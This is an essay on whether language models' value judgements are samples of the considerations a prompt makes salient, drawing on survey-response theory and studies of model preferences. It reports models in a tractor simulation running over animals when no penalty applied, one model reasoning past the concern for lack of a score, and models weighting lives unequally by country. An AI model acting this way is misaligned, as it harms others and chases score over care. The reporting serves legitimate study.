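# Are a language model's answers samples of the considerations its prompt makes salient?

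## What does it mean to call a model's answer a sample of considerations?

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers often ask them questions about value, such as which of two outcomes is better or how many lives in one country are worth one life in another. A model's answer can change even when the question stays the same and only the task around it changes.

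In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made five models choose between pairs from a list of fifty outcomes. The pair was either presented alone or included in a task where the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. One outcome was preventing AI self-modification, and seven others were each preventing one death in a different region of the world. In the school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in every other setting. The ranking of all fifty outcomes changed little from task to task, but one would not want the choice between preventing self-modification and preventing a death to depend on the writing assignment.

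Political scientists have long seen similar shifts in surveys of people. One of their explanations, the consideration-sampling account, is that most respondents have no finished opinion to report and answer from whichever reasons come to mind. Each answer averages a sample of considerations, weighted towards those recently made salient. This is an established theory about people, though it has critics, but it is a hypothesis about language models. The hypothesis concerns a model's expressed values, meaning whatever its answer or choice favours, with no assumption about what underlies them.

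### How a language model arrives at an answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: the question, the developer's instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A long answer takes many of these picks, though a forced choice between two options can take only one, "A" or "B".

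A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a model gives "A" a 60% probability and "B" 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely token, so the answer is "A" every time, apart from small irregularities in the servers that run the model.

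The scores depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in web pages, books and other text, much of it written by people who disagree with one another. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example answers, human ratings of the model's own answers and automatically scored tasks, so that the model follows instructions and behaves as they want. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even during conversations.

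### Zaller and Feldman's three axioms

Zaller and Feldman (1992) present the theory in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, where they define a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue over another. Their example is a person who thinks of "Pentagon waste" while deciding how to answer a question about defence spending. That thought may well determine the answer. If the person had thought of a foreign threat instead, they might have given the opposite answer, even though their beliefs about waste and the threat were the same.

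Three axioms turn this into a model. Under the ambivalence axiom, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, so they could answer either way. Under the response axiom, people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. Under the accessibility axiom, which considerations are salient is partly random, but those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to come to mind. Somebody who has thought hard about defence may average over many considerations, while somebody hurrying through a questionnaire may have only one.

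Zaller and Feldman imagine a person whose considerations on some issue are 80% liberal and 20% conservative. If each answer rests on one random draw, this person answers liberally 80% of the time and gives the same answer in two interviews only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the person instead draws five considerations independently and goes with the majority, the answer is liberal about 94% of the time and two interviews agree 89% of the time. A larger sample makes the answers more consistent, even though the person's considerations are the same. A reminder just before the question can also shift the answer.

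Zaller and Feldman were arguing against two older explanations of why people's survey answers change. In 1980, American interviewers asked the same people the same questions six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that much of this instability comes from people who have no real attitude on the matter and, out of politeness, choose almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have true and very stable attitudes, which vague survey questions measure with error. Zaller and Feldman agree with Converse that vague questions don't fully explain the instability, but they argue that even an answer that changes can rest on a reason the person really holds.

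Converse's worry also applies indirectly to language models, through the human ratings used in post-training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no settled preference on contested questions, so their ratings carry little or no information about values. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method for training on such ratings.) The argument does not apply to ratings where one answer is clearly better. Where it does apply, developers may be training models towards values that the raters did not fully hold.

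### Carrying the axioms over to a model

In the obvious translation, what a model learned in training corresponds to the store of considerations. The prompt corresponds to the interview and the recent events that make some of them salient, and the computation that produces the answer corresponds to the averaging.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model drives a simulated tractor to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model must choose between driving over it without penalty and swerving, which usually uses a little extra fuel. One version of the briefing lists morality, without defining it, among the things the crew is scored on. Under that briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over the animal in 4.5% of encounters, and in one of them its written reasoning began from the thought that "a pig is a living creature". Without the morality item,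 the rate was 98.4%, and its reasoning described the pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Haiku must have had the material for both thoughts from training, and the briefing determined which one it used.

The account would predict that, but the briefing also changed what counted towards the score, and a model that only pursued points would behave the same way. The reasoning of another model, DeepSeek V3.1, points towards this second explanation. Under the briefing without morality, it raised the possibility that it was meant to avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove on, so the consideration came up but did not change what it did. Brazilek and colleagues leave open whether the morality item reminds models of a consideration or just gives them a target.

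It is unclear whether models meet the ambivalence axiom. They can write a competent case for either side of most public questions, but being able to state a reason is not the same as being moved by it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers a more direct hint. It allowed 24 models to answer "depends" or "equal preference" instead of forcing a choice, and they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences. The models could be responding like a person who sees both sides, but this could equally be a habit of caution from post-training, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

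The comparison with survey respondents is even looser for memory. A respondent arrives with yesterday's news in mind, but a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developer supplies a memory, usually by putting notes from earlier conversations into the new prompt. So for a model, "recently thought about" can only mean "present in the context window", including whatever the model has written there. In *HarvestBench*, a fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no record of the earlier ones. The results can look odd. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, crushed some hay bales as "safe to flatten" and steered around others to avoid damaging them.

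People forget how an interview began, whereas a model can draw on the whole prompt for each new token. For a model, accessibility therefore has to mean how much weight a part of the prompt gets, not whether the model can recall it, and the weight can be close to nothing. When Brazilek and colleagues switched off Haiku's written reasoning and kept the morality briefing, Haiku ran over 94.3% of the animals, even though the word "morality" was in its context window the whole time. A consideration is salient, in the sense the account needs, only if the model is likely to use it.

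The most pointed objection to applying Zaller and Feldman's theory to models concerns the random draw. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) say that researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents "implicitly transfer" the theory to them, and they think the transfer fails. They described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey to two models, each by 31 attributes such as country, age and personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people who share a profile differ a good deal, as they should if each draws from their own store of considerations, whereas the models gave something close to the typical answer for the profile. Suchecki and Florès conclude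 that a model behaves less like a sampled respondent than like a judge who applies a fixed rule to a few cues.

I would not be in the spirit of the evidence to read this as a refutation.

The finding counts more against the idea that a model draws considerations at random than against the idea that it averages them. A rule that adds up the separate effects of the attributes recovered 93% to 94% of what a more flexible rule could predict about the models' answers, and 92% for people. Averaging over considerations would produce roughly this additive pattern. The prompts also gave each model a detailed list of the person's values, so it had little need to draw on anything else. A question without that list would be a fairer test of which considerations a model supplies itself.

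### Two senses of "sampling"

The word "sampling" can be confusing here because engineers already use it for token sampling, the random choice of the next token according to the model's probabilities. Temperature affects that choice. Consideration sampling is the selection of the reasons that shape an answer from all those the model could have used. If the account is right, the prompt influences which reasons are selected.

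Suchecki and Florès happened to measure something close to both. They gave GPT-5-mini each prompt three times, in separate calls with no shared history and at its fixed temperature of 1, and 29.5% of the pairs of answers differed. Only chance in generating the text could have caused those differences. When they removed the three most influential attributes from each description, 52.9% of the answers changed, and the increase over 29.5% comes from the change in the prompt.

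Lowering a model's temperature reduces the randomness in its answers but does not remove the effect of the prompt. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, compare countries under their five writing tasks. Its choices differed significantly between tasks in 22 of 60 comparisons at temperature 1 and in 26 of 60 at 0.2. At zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so each question needs only one run and they could not repeat the significance test. But the video-blog script still produced the ranking that leaned least towards the rich countries of the Global North, as it did at every other temperature.

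When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the random choice of tokens can also make the choice of considerations random. If the model happens to write "living creature" instead of "obstacle", it computes everything after that from text that includes the phrase, and the rest of its reasoning may follow from it. This is the closest a model comes to the accessibility axiom. When a model answers in one token without reasoning first, no considerations are drawn at random, because the same prompt yields the same probabilities. "Sample" is then only shorthand for a set of weights on the considerations, which changes with the prompt.

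### Two rival accounts

Two other accounts could also explain why a model's answer changes with the prompt, so the change alone does not show that the answer is a sample of considerations. On the trait account, a model has stable values and its answers reflect them with some error, much as Achen thought survey answers reflect respondents' attitudes. On the simulator account, a model infers from the prompt which character or author is speaking and answers as that character or author would.

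The school essay fits the simulator account easily, since Sonnet 4.6 may have written what it assumed a pupil would think. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiment cannot distinguish a shift in a model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. In a tractor experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, four lines of driving instructions, none of which mentions animals, raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over animals from about 4% to 39%. They go further than Trhlik and colleagues and suspect that the lines changed the persona from a moral agent to a driver following the manual. On the consideration-sampling account, the lines made the rules for operating the machine salient and displaced considerations about the pig.

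## Does the account explain how people answer framed questions?

Zaller and Feldman wanted one explanation for two facts that survey researchers had mostly handled separately. People often change their answers for no visible reason, as about half did in the 1980 interviews. Answers also shift in a predictable direction when the questionnaire changes. In the best-known example, a Cold War experiment, interviewers asked half of a sample whether the United States should let in communist reporters, and 37% agreed. They first asked the other half whether Russia should let in American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half then agreed to let in communist reporters.

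On the consideration-sampling account, the earlier question brings up a reason many people would not have thought of by themselves, that a country asking for access ought to grant it. Fixed attitudes plus random error can't produce this result, because both halves of the sample would make the same errors at about the same rate. A defender of the trait account could still say that the earlier question changed what people took the later one to be about. Someone might firmly oppose communist reporters and just as firmly favour equal treatment, and take the later question to be about whichever had just come up.

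The account is more informative about whose answers should change. If nearly all of a person's considerations favour one side, one more on the other side should make little difference, but it could tip someone who is evenly split. Zaller and Feldman recount that Roger Tourangeau and colleagues reported this pattern in 1989. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important, earlier questions shifted answers by 4 percentage points on abortion, 8 on welfare, 34 on aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and 36 on defence spending. The average shift was 19 points, and other people's answers did not shift. Random error would not make ambivalent people's answers follow the preceding question, though it might make them noisier.

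Some survey effects can also be explained by people misreporting their opinions. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. This may have made group membership salient, or some people may have hidden their approval from the interviewer. Zaller and Feldman prefer the first explanation, but they concede that the evidence fits both and that deliberate misreporting would be inconsistent with their account.

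### The 1987 pilot study

These experiments show people's considerations only indirectly, through their answers. To observe them more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey programme. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and spoke to 360 in a second round a month later. They asked whether government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should aid black Americans, and whether it should cut or expand its services.

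A random half of the sample answered each question in the usual way and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds (the "retrospective" probe). The other half got the "stop-and-think" probe, which made them talk before they answered. On job guarantees, for instance, the interviewer read the question and asked what came to mind about government making sure that everyone has a good standard of living. The interviewer then asked about letting each person get ahead on their own, read the question again and took the answer. Everyone got the same type of probe in both months. Coders later marked which side each remark favoured, and about three-quarters clearly favoured one.

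Zaller and Feldman counted people as ambivalent on an issue if, over the two interviews, they made opposing remarks, said they were torn, or made a remark that partly supported each side. By this measure, 36% to 48% of the retrospective half were ambivalent, depending on the issue, and roughly 75% of the stop-and-think half. The retrospective figures are probably too low, since people who have just answered will mostly mention reasons for that answer. The stop-and-think figure may be too high, because that probe asked about both sides of the issue in turn, and some people may have made remarks that would never have influenced their answers. Zaller and Feldman argue that the probes only asked people what the question's own phrases meant to them. But as they admitted in their first report on the pilot, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), it is hard to know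 how much people cared about what they brought up.

The account predicts that people whose considerations all point one way will give stable answers. To test this, Zaller and Feldman scored each person's remarks on an issue across both interviews. With L liberal remarks, C conservative ones and A ambivalent ones, the score is

consistency = |L − C| / (L + C + A).

Someone who made three liberal remarks and one conservative remark would score 0.5. In the retrospective half, 87% to 96% of the people who scored 1 gave the same answer in both months, depending on the question, compared with 50% to 59% of those who scored 0. Only 7 to 11 people per question scored 0. In the stop-and-think half, the figures were 73% to 88% and 54% to 63%. The relationship was statistically significant in five of the six tests and narrowly missed significance in the sixth. If people simply averaged their considerations,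 the figures would be 100% and 50%. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the shortfall to coding errors, since coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of cases.

The retrospective result is weaker evidence than it looks because respondents were explaining an answer they had just given. Someone who answered liberally in May and conservatively in June would naturally give a liberal explanation and then a conservative one, and would get a low consistency score whatever had caused the change. The stop-and-think remarks are a better test because respondents made them before answering, and the relationship was weaker for those remarks.

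Zaller and Feldman also found that consistency calculated from one interview alone barely predicted whether a person's answer would change. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the account. If each remark were an independent draw from a person's store of considerations, someone who mentioned both sides in May would tend to have a more evenly divided store than someone who mentioned only one, and so should have been more likely to switch by June.

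Zaller and Feldman think that people fall into one way of seeing an issue, which then keeps them from seeing it the other way. Their example is a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. This suggests that considerations come to mind in groups. The person's reading of the question may change from one interview to the next, and that reading then determines which considerations follow.

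It is also unclear whether people average at all. Zaller and Feldman tested this in 1987 and tentatively concluded that a single dominant consideration fitted the evidence better than a sum over several. Their 1992 axiom allows for both, because the average of one consideration is that consideration. This makes the axiom harder to refute. "Averaging" is perhaps best read as a convenient assumption about how people combine several reasons.

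### Why didn't thinking first make answers steadier?

If answers are averages of small samples, larger samples should make them steadier. The stop-and-think probe was meant to enlarge the sample by getting people to call up more considerations than they normally would. Of the seventeen predictions that Zaller and Feldman list, the prediction that the probe would make answers steadier is the only one they mark as not confirmed.

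The table shows the correlation between people's answers in May and June, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Each cell lists the retrospective half first and the stop-and-think half second.

| Political awareness | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.64 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.51 |
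| High | 0.70 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.86 |

The people who thought first were less consistent in eight of the nine comparisons. Each correlation comes from only 29 to 62 people, so no single one is strong evidence, but the overall pattern goes against the prediction.

The account did better on another test. Zaller and Feldman expected that if thinking made answers more reliable, it would also make them fit people's general views on social welfare more closely. Among the most politically aware 40% of respondents, general views predicted answers twice as strongly in the stop-and-think half as in the other half. Among the least aware 40%, the relationship was no stronger in the stop-and-think half and may have been weaker.

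A flaw in the design complicates both tests. Only the retrospective questions explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware, 38% of people asked the retrospective questions gave no opinion, against 4% of those asked the stop-and-think questions. Many people with weak opinions therefore dropped out of the retrospective group but stayed in the other, which would make the retrospective group look more consistent even if thinking first had no effect. This could explain the whole result among the least aware. It is a less convincing explanation for the most aware, whose gap in "no opinion" answers was much smaller, but their drop in consistency was also smaller.

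Another possibility is that thinking first does unsettle people. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in several experiments that when people were asked to explain their attitudes, the attitudes they reported predicted their behavior less well, especially when they knew little about the subject. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons think of what is easy to put into words and neglect their feelings, so they consult more considerations but the sample is unrepresentative. Zaller and Feldman note that less politically aware people seem to rely more on feelings, which would explain why the probe disrupted their answers most.

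A biased sample can still give stable answers. The person in Zaller and Feldman's example whose considerations are 80% liberal, and who answers by the majority of five independent draws, would give the same answer in two interviews 89% of the time. Suppose that many of the liberal considerations are feelings, and that the considerations the person can easily put into words are split evenly. If the person draws only from these, the two answers match just 50% of the time, compared with 68% for a single draw from the full set. But if the easily worded considerations were 95% conservative, the answers would be very stable and would misrepresent the person badly. So Wilson's explanation fits the drop in consistency only if the considerations people can put into words are more evenly balanced than the full set.

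Nobody measured that in the pilot, and Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that they came up with the explanation after the fact. It keeps the idea that people answer from whatever is on their minds but drops the prediction that more thought makes answers steadier. Losing that prediction matters for any plan to make a language model's answers steadier by having it reason first. Without an independent way to tell whether a sample is representative, the account could explain either outcome.

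### The disease problem

In the reporters experiment, the earlier question arguably gave people a new reason. Equivalence framing is a harder case for the account because it describes the same facts in different words. In the standard example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, even though it was the same programme.

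Tversky and Kahneman explained this without any appeal to reasons coming to mind. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. They later estimated, from choices about money, that the value of a gain grows roughly as its size to the power 0.88. If we borrow that number and take the probabilities at face value, a one-third chance of saving 600 people is worth

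(1/3) × (600/200)^0.88 ≈ 0.88

times as much as saving 200 for certain, so people prefer certainty. For losses, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is

(2/3) × (600/400)^0.88 ≈ 0.95

times as bad as 400 certain deaths, so people prefer to gamble. The wording sets the reference point, and the shape of the curve does the rest.

The consideration-sampling account can also offer an explanation, since it requires only that the wording make some considerations easier to think of. "Saved" might bring to mind the thought that one shouldn't gamble with lives already secured, and "die" the thought that one can't just let 400 people die. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had participants list their thoughts about the problem. People who read about lives saved listed arguments for the certain option earlier and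 more often than people who read about deaths. This difference statistically accounted for at least part of the framing effect. People could also produce this result by choosing first and finding arguments afterwards, so Wall and colleagues manipulated which arguments participants started with. That weakened the framing effect, as one would expect if the arguments helped cause it.

They were testing query theory, which holds that people ask their memory a series of questions and that the order of the questions affects what they retrieve. This is close to the consideration-sampling account, but it also explains why one side's considerations come to mind first. It doesn't rule out prospect theory, because a curved value function could make the certain option attractive, and that attraction could then bring arguments for that option to mind.

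Another possibility is that the two descriptions aren't equivalent to the people who read them. Patients are more willing to accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate. A doctor who chooses to talk about survival may be hinting that the treatment is good, and a patient who takes the hint is being sensible. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask in their review of the psychology of framing whether framing effects are "a rational response to variation in linguistic content". If they are, the frame does supply a new consideration, though an unstated one.

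Researchers have reported framing effects of this kind in hundreds of papers, so the basic finding is not in much doubt, but it is less clear how far it holds for any given person. Tversky and Kahneman compared different groups, so their results cannot show that any one person would answer the two frames inconsistently. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, gave the same people both frames while varying the disease, the number of people affected, the probabilities and the time allowed. The size of the framing effect depended on people's attitudes to risk and styles of thinking, which they measured on five scales. The consideration-sampling account can accommodate this by supposing that different people have different stores of considerations, but it does not predict which scales would matter.

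### Do frames change what comes to mind, or how much it matters?

The account should apply best to emphasis framing, where the presentation makes one set of considerations stand out. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan, as the account predicts. But the stories changed how important people thought public order was, not how accessible the ideas of free speech and public order were relative to each other. A second experiment with a simulated electronic news service replicated the findings.

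This is a problem for the accessibility axiom as Zaller and Feldman wrote it. Suppose everyone who hears about a Klan rally already thinks of both free speech and public order. Then a frame can't bring either idea to mind, and can only change how much weight people give each one. A defender might reply that both ideas are unusually obvious in this case, and that accessibility would matter more for considerations people tend to overlook, such as equal treatment of reporters. That seems plausible, but the Klan experiments don't test it.

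The other option is to define salience in people as in language models, as the likelihood of using a consideration. An idea that seems more important is then more salient by definition, so this version is consistent with Nelson and colleagues' result. But it explains less. Under the original axiom, a consideration has influence because the person has thought about it recently. If salience just means influence, recency is one possible cause among several, and anyone using the account has to say which cause is at work in each case.

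Gabriel Lenz challenged the evidence for priming, where an idea becomes salient before people answer. He followed the same people over time and found that much apparent priming was people learning where their preferred candidate or party stood and adopting that position. Researchers had often inferred priming from elections in which people's views on an issue matched their choice of candidate more closely after a campaign or the news stressed that issue. This looked as if the issue had come to weigh more in the choice, but the match can also improve when people change their views to fit their choice.

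That undermines some of the evidence Zaller and Feldman drew on, particularly about television news and campaigns, but it does little to weaken the experiments on question order. Nobody in the reporters experiment learned a party's position from the question about American reporters, and random assignment rules out that one half of the sample had different views to begin with.

Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park raised a more basic doubt in 1986. People may keep a running judgement that they update as information comes in, and then forget the information. When asked, they report the judgement, and whatever reasons come to mind have little to do with it. Such a judgement would be more like a stable trait than a fresh sample. In the pilot, however, people's remarks correlated with their answers, at an average of about 0.70 for remarks made after answering and 0.40 for remarks made before. The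 larger figure could reflect people justifying their answers, and Zaller and Feldman say that neither figure shows the thoughts caused the answers. They also argue that people are more likely to keep running judgements of other people, such as candidates, than of policies, because there are too many policy questions, most of them too obscure, for anyone to keep a tally on each. At the time, even the strongest supporters of the idea had found no evidence that people keep running judgements of policies.

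### Zaller's revision and the size of framing effects

John Zaller had built the account into a larger theory in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In that theory, people receive messages from politicians and the media, accept those that suit their existing leanings, and later sample from what they have accepted. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller still thought this core model worked well, but he withdrew the claim to have explained public opinion as a whole. The theory covers the positions people state in surveys when leaders have shaped those positions. It leaves out opinions that leaders can't easily change, some of which may not even show up in polls. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls did not show so deep a commitment.

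Lenz's work troubled Zaller for a related reason. It gave strong evidence that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," as Zaller puts it. An opinion can therefore respond to the influences the theory describes and still have little effect on what the person does.

Zaller also says he never fully worked out why survey answers are so unstable. Interviewers asked 1,352 people in 1990 and again in 1992 to place their views on government services on a seven-point scale, and only 22% chose the same point both times. Another 32% moved but stayed on the same side or near the middle. Of those who took the most extreme position in favour of fewer services in 1990, 20% favoured more services in 1992.

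Both the trait account and the consideration-sampling account can explain numbers like these. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues showed in 2008 that people's views look much more stable when averaged over many survey questions, and Zaller accepts this. Achen would expect it because averaging cancels measurement errors, and Zaller because many answers draw on more of a person's considerations than a single answer does. If instability comes from vague questions, it should affect everybody, but if it comes from weak or conflicting attitudes, it should be more common among people who pay little attention to politics. Achen found almost no difference between the politically sophisticated and everybody else. Later researchers with better data usually found that the less informed are less stable, but that this explains only part of the instability. Zaller concludes that there is some truth in both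 explanations, and that working out what people mean by their answers is "a long way from being resolved".

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames. The account easily explains the small effects under competition, because two opposing frames make considerations on both sides salient and the average barely moves. It explains the behaviour result less well. If people decide what to do by the same sort of sampling, a frame should affect their actions about as much as their answers, unless something else, such as habit or the effort of acting, limits its effect on actions.

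Frames may also work differently on issues where people have already taken sides. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Frames and party cues moved voters further towards their own party's position, whichever side the frame favoured. On a simple averaging model, an argument against a voter's side should pull the answer at least slightly towards the other side. The account fits this result only if the argument reminded voters of their party more strongly than it gave them a reason to disagree with it.

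## Do language models have stable values, as the trait account says?

The way developers build models gives some support to the trait account, which treats a model's answers as imperfect reports of stable values. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so the same weights produce its answers today and next month. Developers also use post-training to give a model a particular character, and some publish detailed specifications of the values they want it to have. On the trait account, any one answer may mislead, perhaps because of an odd phrase or the order of the options, but over enough questions the errors should cancel out and leave a consistent set of values.

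The best-known evidence for stable values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The larger models' choices were consistent enough to describe by assigning one number to each outcome, and the researchers conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

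### From choices to utilities

The outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two of them, labelled A and B, and the model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and averaged over both orders, because models sometimes favour one letter when a choice is close. A list of 500 outcomes has almost 125,000 possible pairs, so they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about. It favoured pairs that seemed close in value and pairs whose outcomes had few comparisons so far.

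They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. For outcome x it follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x), and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

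Suppose a model prefers a 10% fall in global poverty to the discovery of a new species in 17 of 20 trials, or 85%, and prefers the new species to a kayak in 14 of 20, or 70%. For simplicity, give every outcome the same spread, chosen so that the square root of any two outcomes' summed variances equals 1. On a standard bell curve, 85% lies below 1.04 and 70% lies below 0.52. If we set the kayak's utility at 0, the new species gets 0.52 and the fall in poverty gets 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56. From these utilities we can predict a comparison that hasn't been run yet. The model should prefer the fall in poverty to the kayak with probability Φ(1.56), or about 94%. If it did so only 60% of the time, no three utilities with equal spreads could fit all three results.

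Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted utilities on comparisons they had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. An outcome's utility was also easier to predict from a larger model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

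The most widely quoted results are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. To get these, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives N and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

Suppose two countries have the same slope, a = 0.5, and the second country's curve lies 1.15 higher. Then N lives in the first are worth one life in the second when 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. If someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it values one country's people above another's, it may answer no.

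Because of the logarithm, exchange rates change much more easily than rankings. If the gap in the example shrank from 1.15 to 0.70, the second country would still rank higher, but the rate would fall from 10 to about 4. This may be why Trhlik and colleagues found that the writing task barely affected the broad ranking of outcomes but changed exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47.

### How far does the coherence go?

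Mazeika and colleagues made superficial changes to the prompt and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all versions. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, added typing errors, altered capitals and punctuation, and asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?". They also replaced the option labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work.

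The basic finding replicates on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, made about countries, religions, animals and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

How impressive this is depends on what counts as a utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice rule has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice. The probability of "A" depends only on the gap between the scores for "A" and "B", and those scores can always be called utilities, so any single choice automatically fits a utility function. The substantive finding is that the same utilities also fit choices between other pairs. The paper also gives the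 trait account some support. An open model was trained to have two known levels of risk aversion, and the paper's method recovered both from choices the model had never seen in training, so such methods can find a stable preference when there is one. Estimated risk preferences differed by a factor of nearly four across the models tested.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use a harder test, which requires a model that prefers A to B to also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, making a seven-step ladder for each outcome. After people and a second model checked the ladders, 100 remained. The model being tested then compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model chose each step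 at least as often as the steps below it.

GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these tests when it answered directly and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so larger models were not always more coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along the seven steps counts as a failure, but a model that always chose the comparison statement would pass. Ajayi and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero, so random token sampling can't explain many of the reversals.

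I think both results can be true. Most pairs from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids differ greatly in value, and a model can rank them consistently while being erratic about small improvements to one outcome. This inconsistency is compatible with the trait account, since people are also unreliable about small differences. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that models keep becoming more coherent as they become more capable.

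### Personality and value questionnaires

Researchers had been giving human questionnaires to models for years before anyone fitted utilities to the models. They usually added up a model's answers and reported that it was, say, more agreeable than the average person. This assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested whether language models' answers reflect underlying traits as people's are thought to. They gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to 365 people and collected roughly 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Psychologists infer a trait of extraversion, for example, because people's answers about making the first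 move at parties and making friends in new places go together. The participants' answers mostly formed the expected groups, but GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's did not. In both models, the main group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing means having less of the trait. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some questions every time, which made the analysis impossible.

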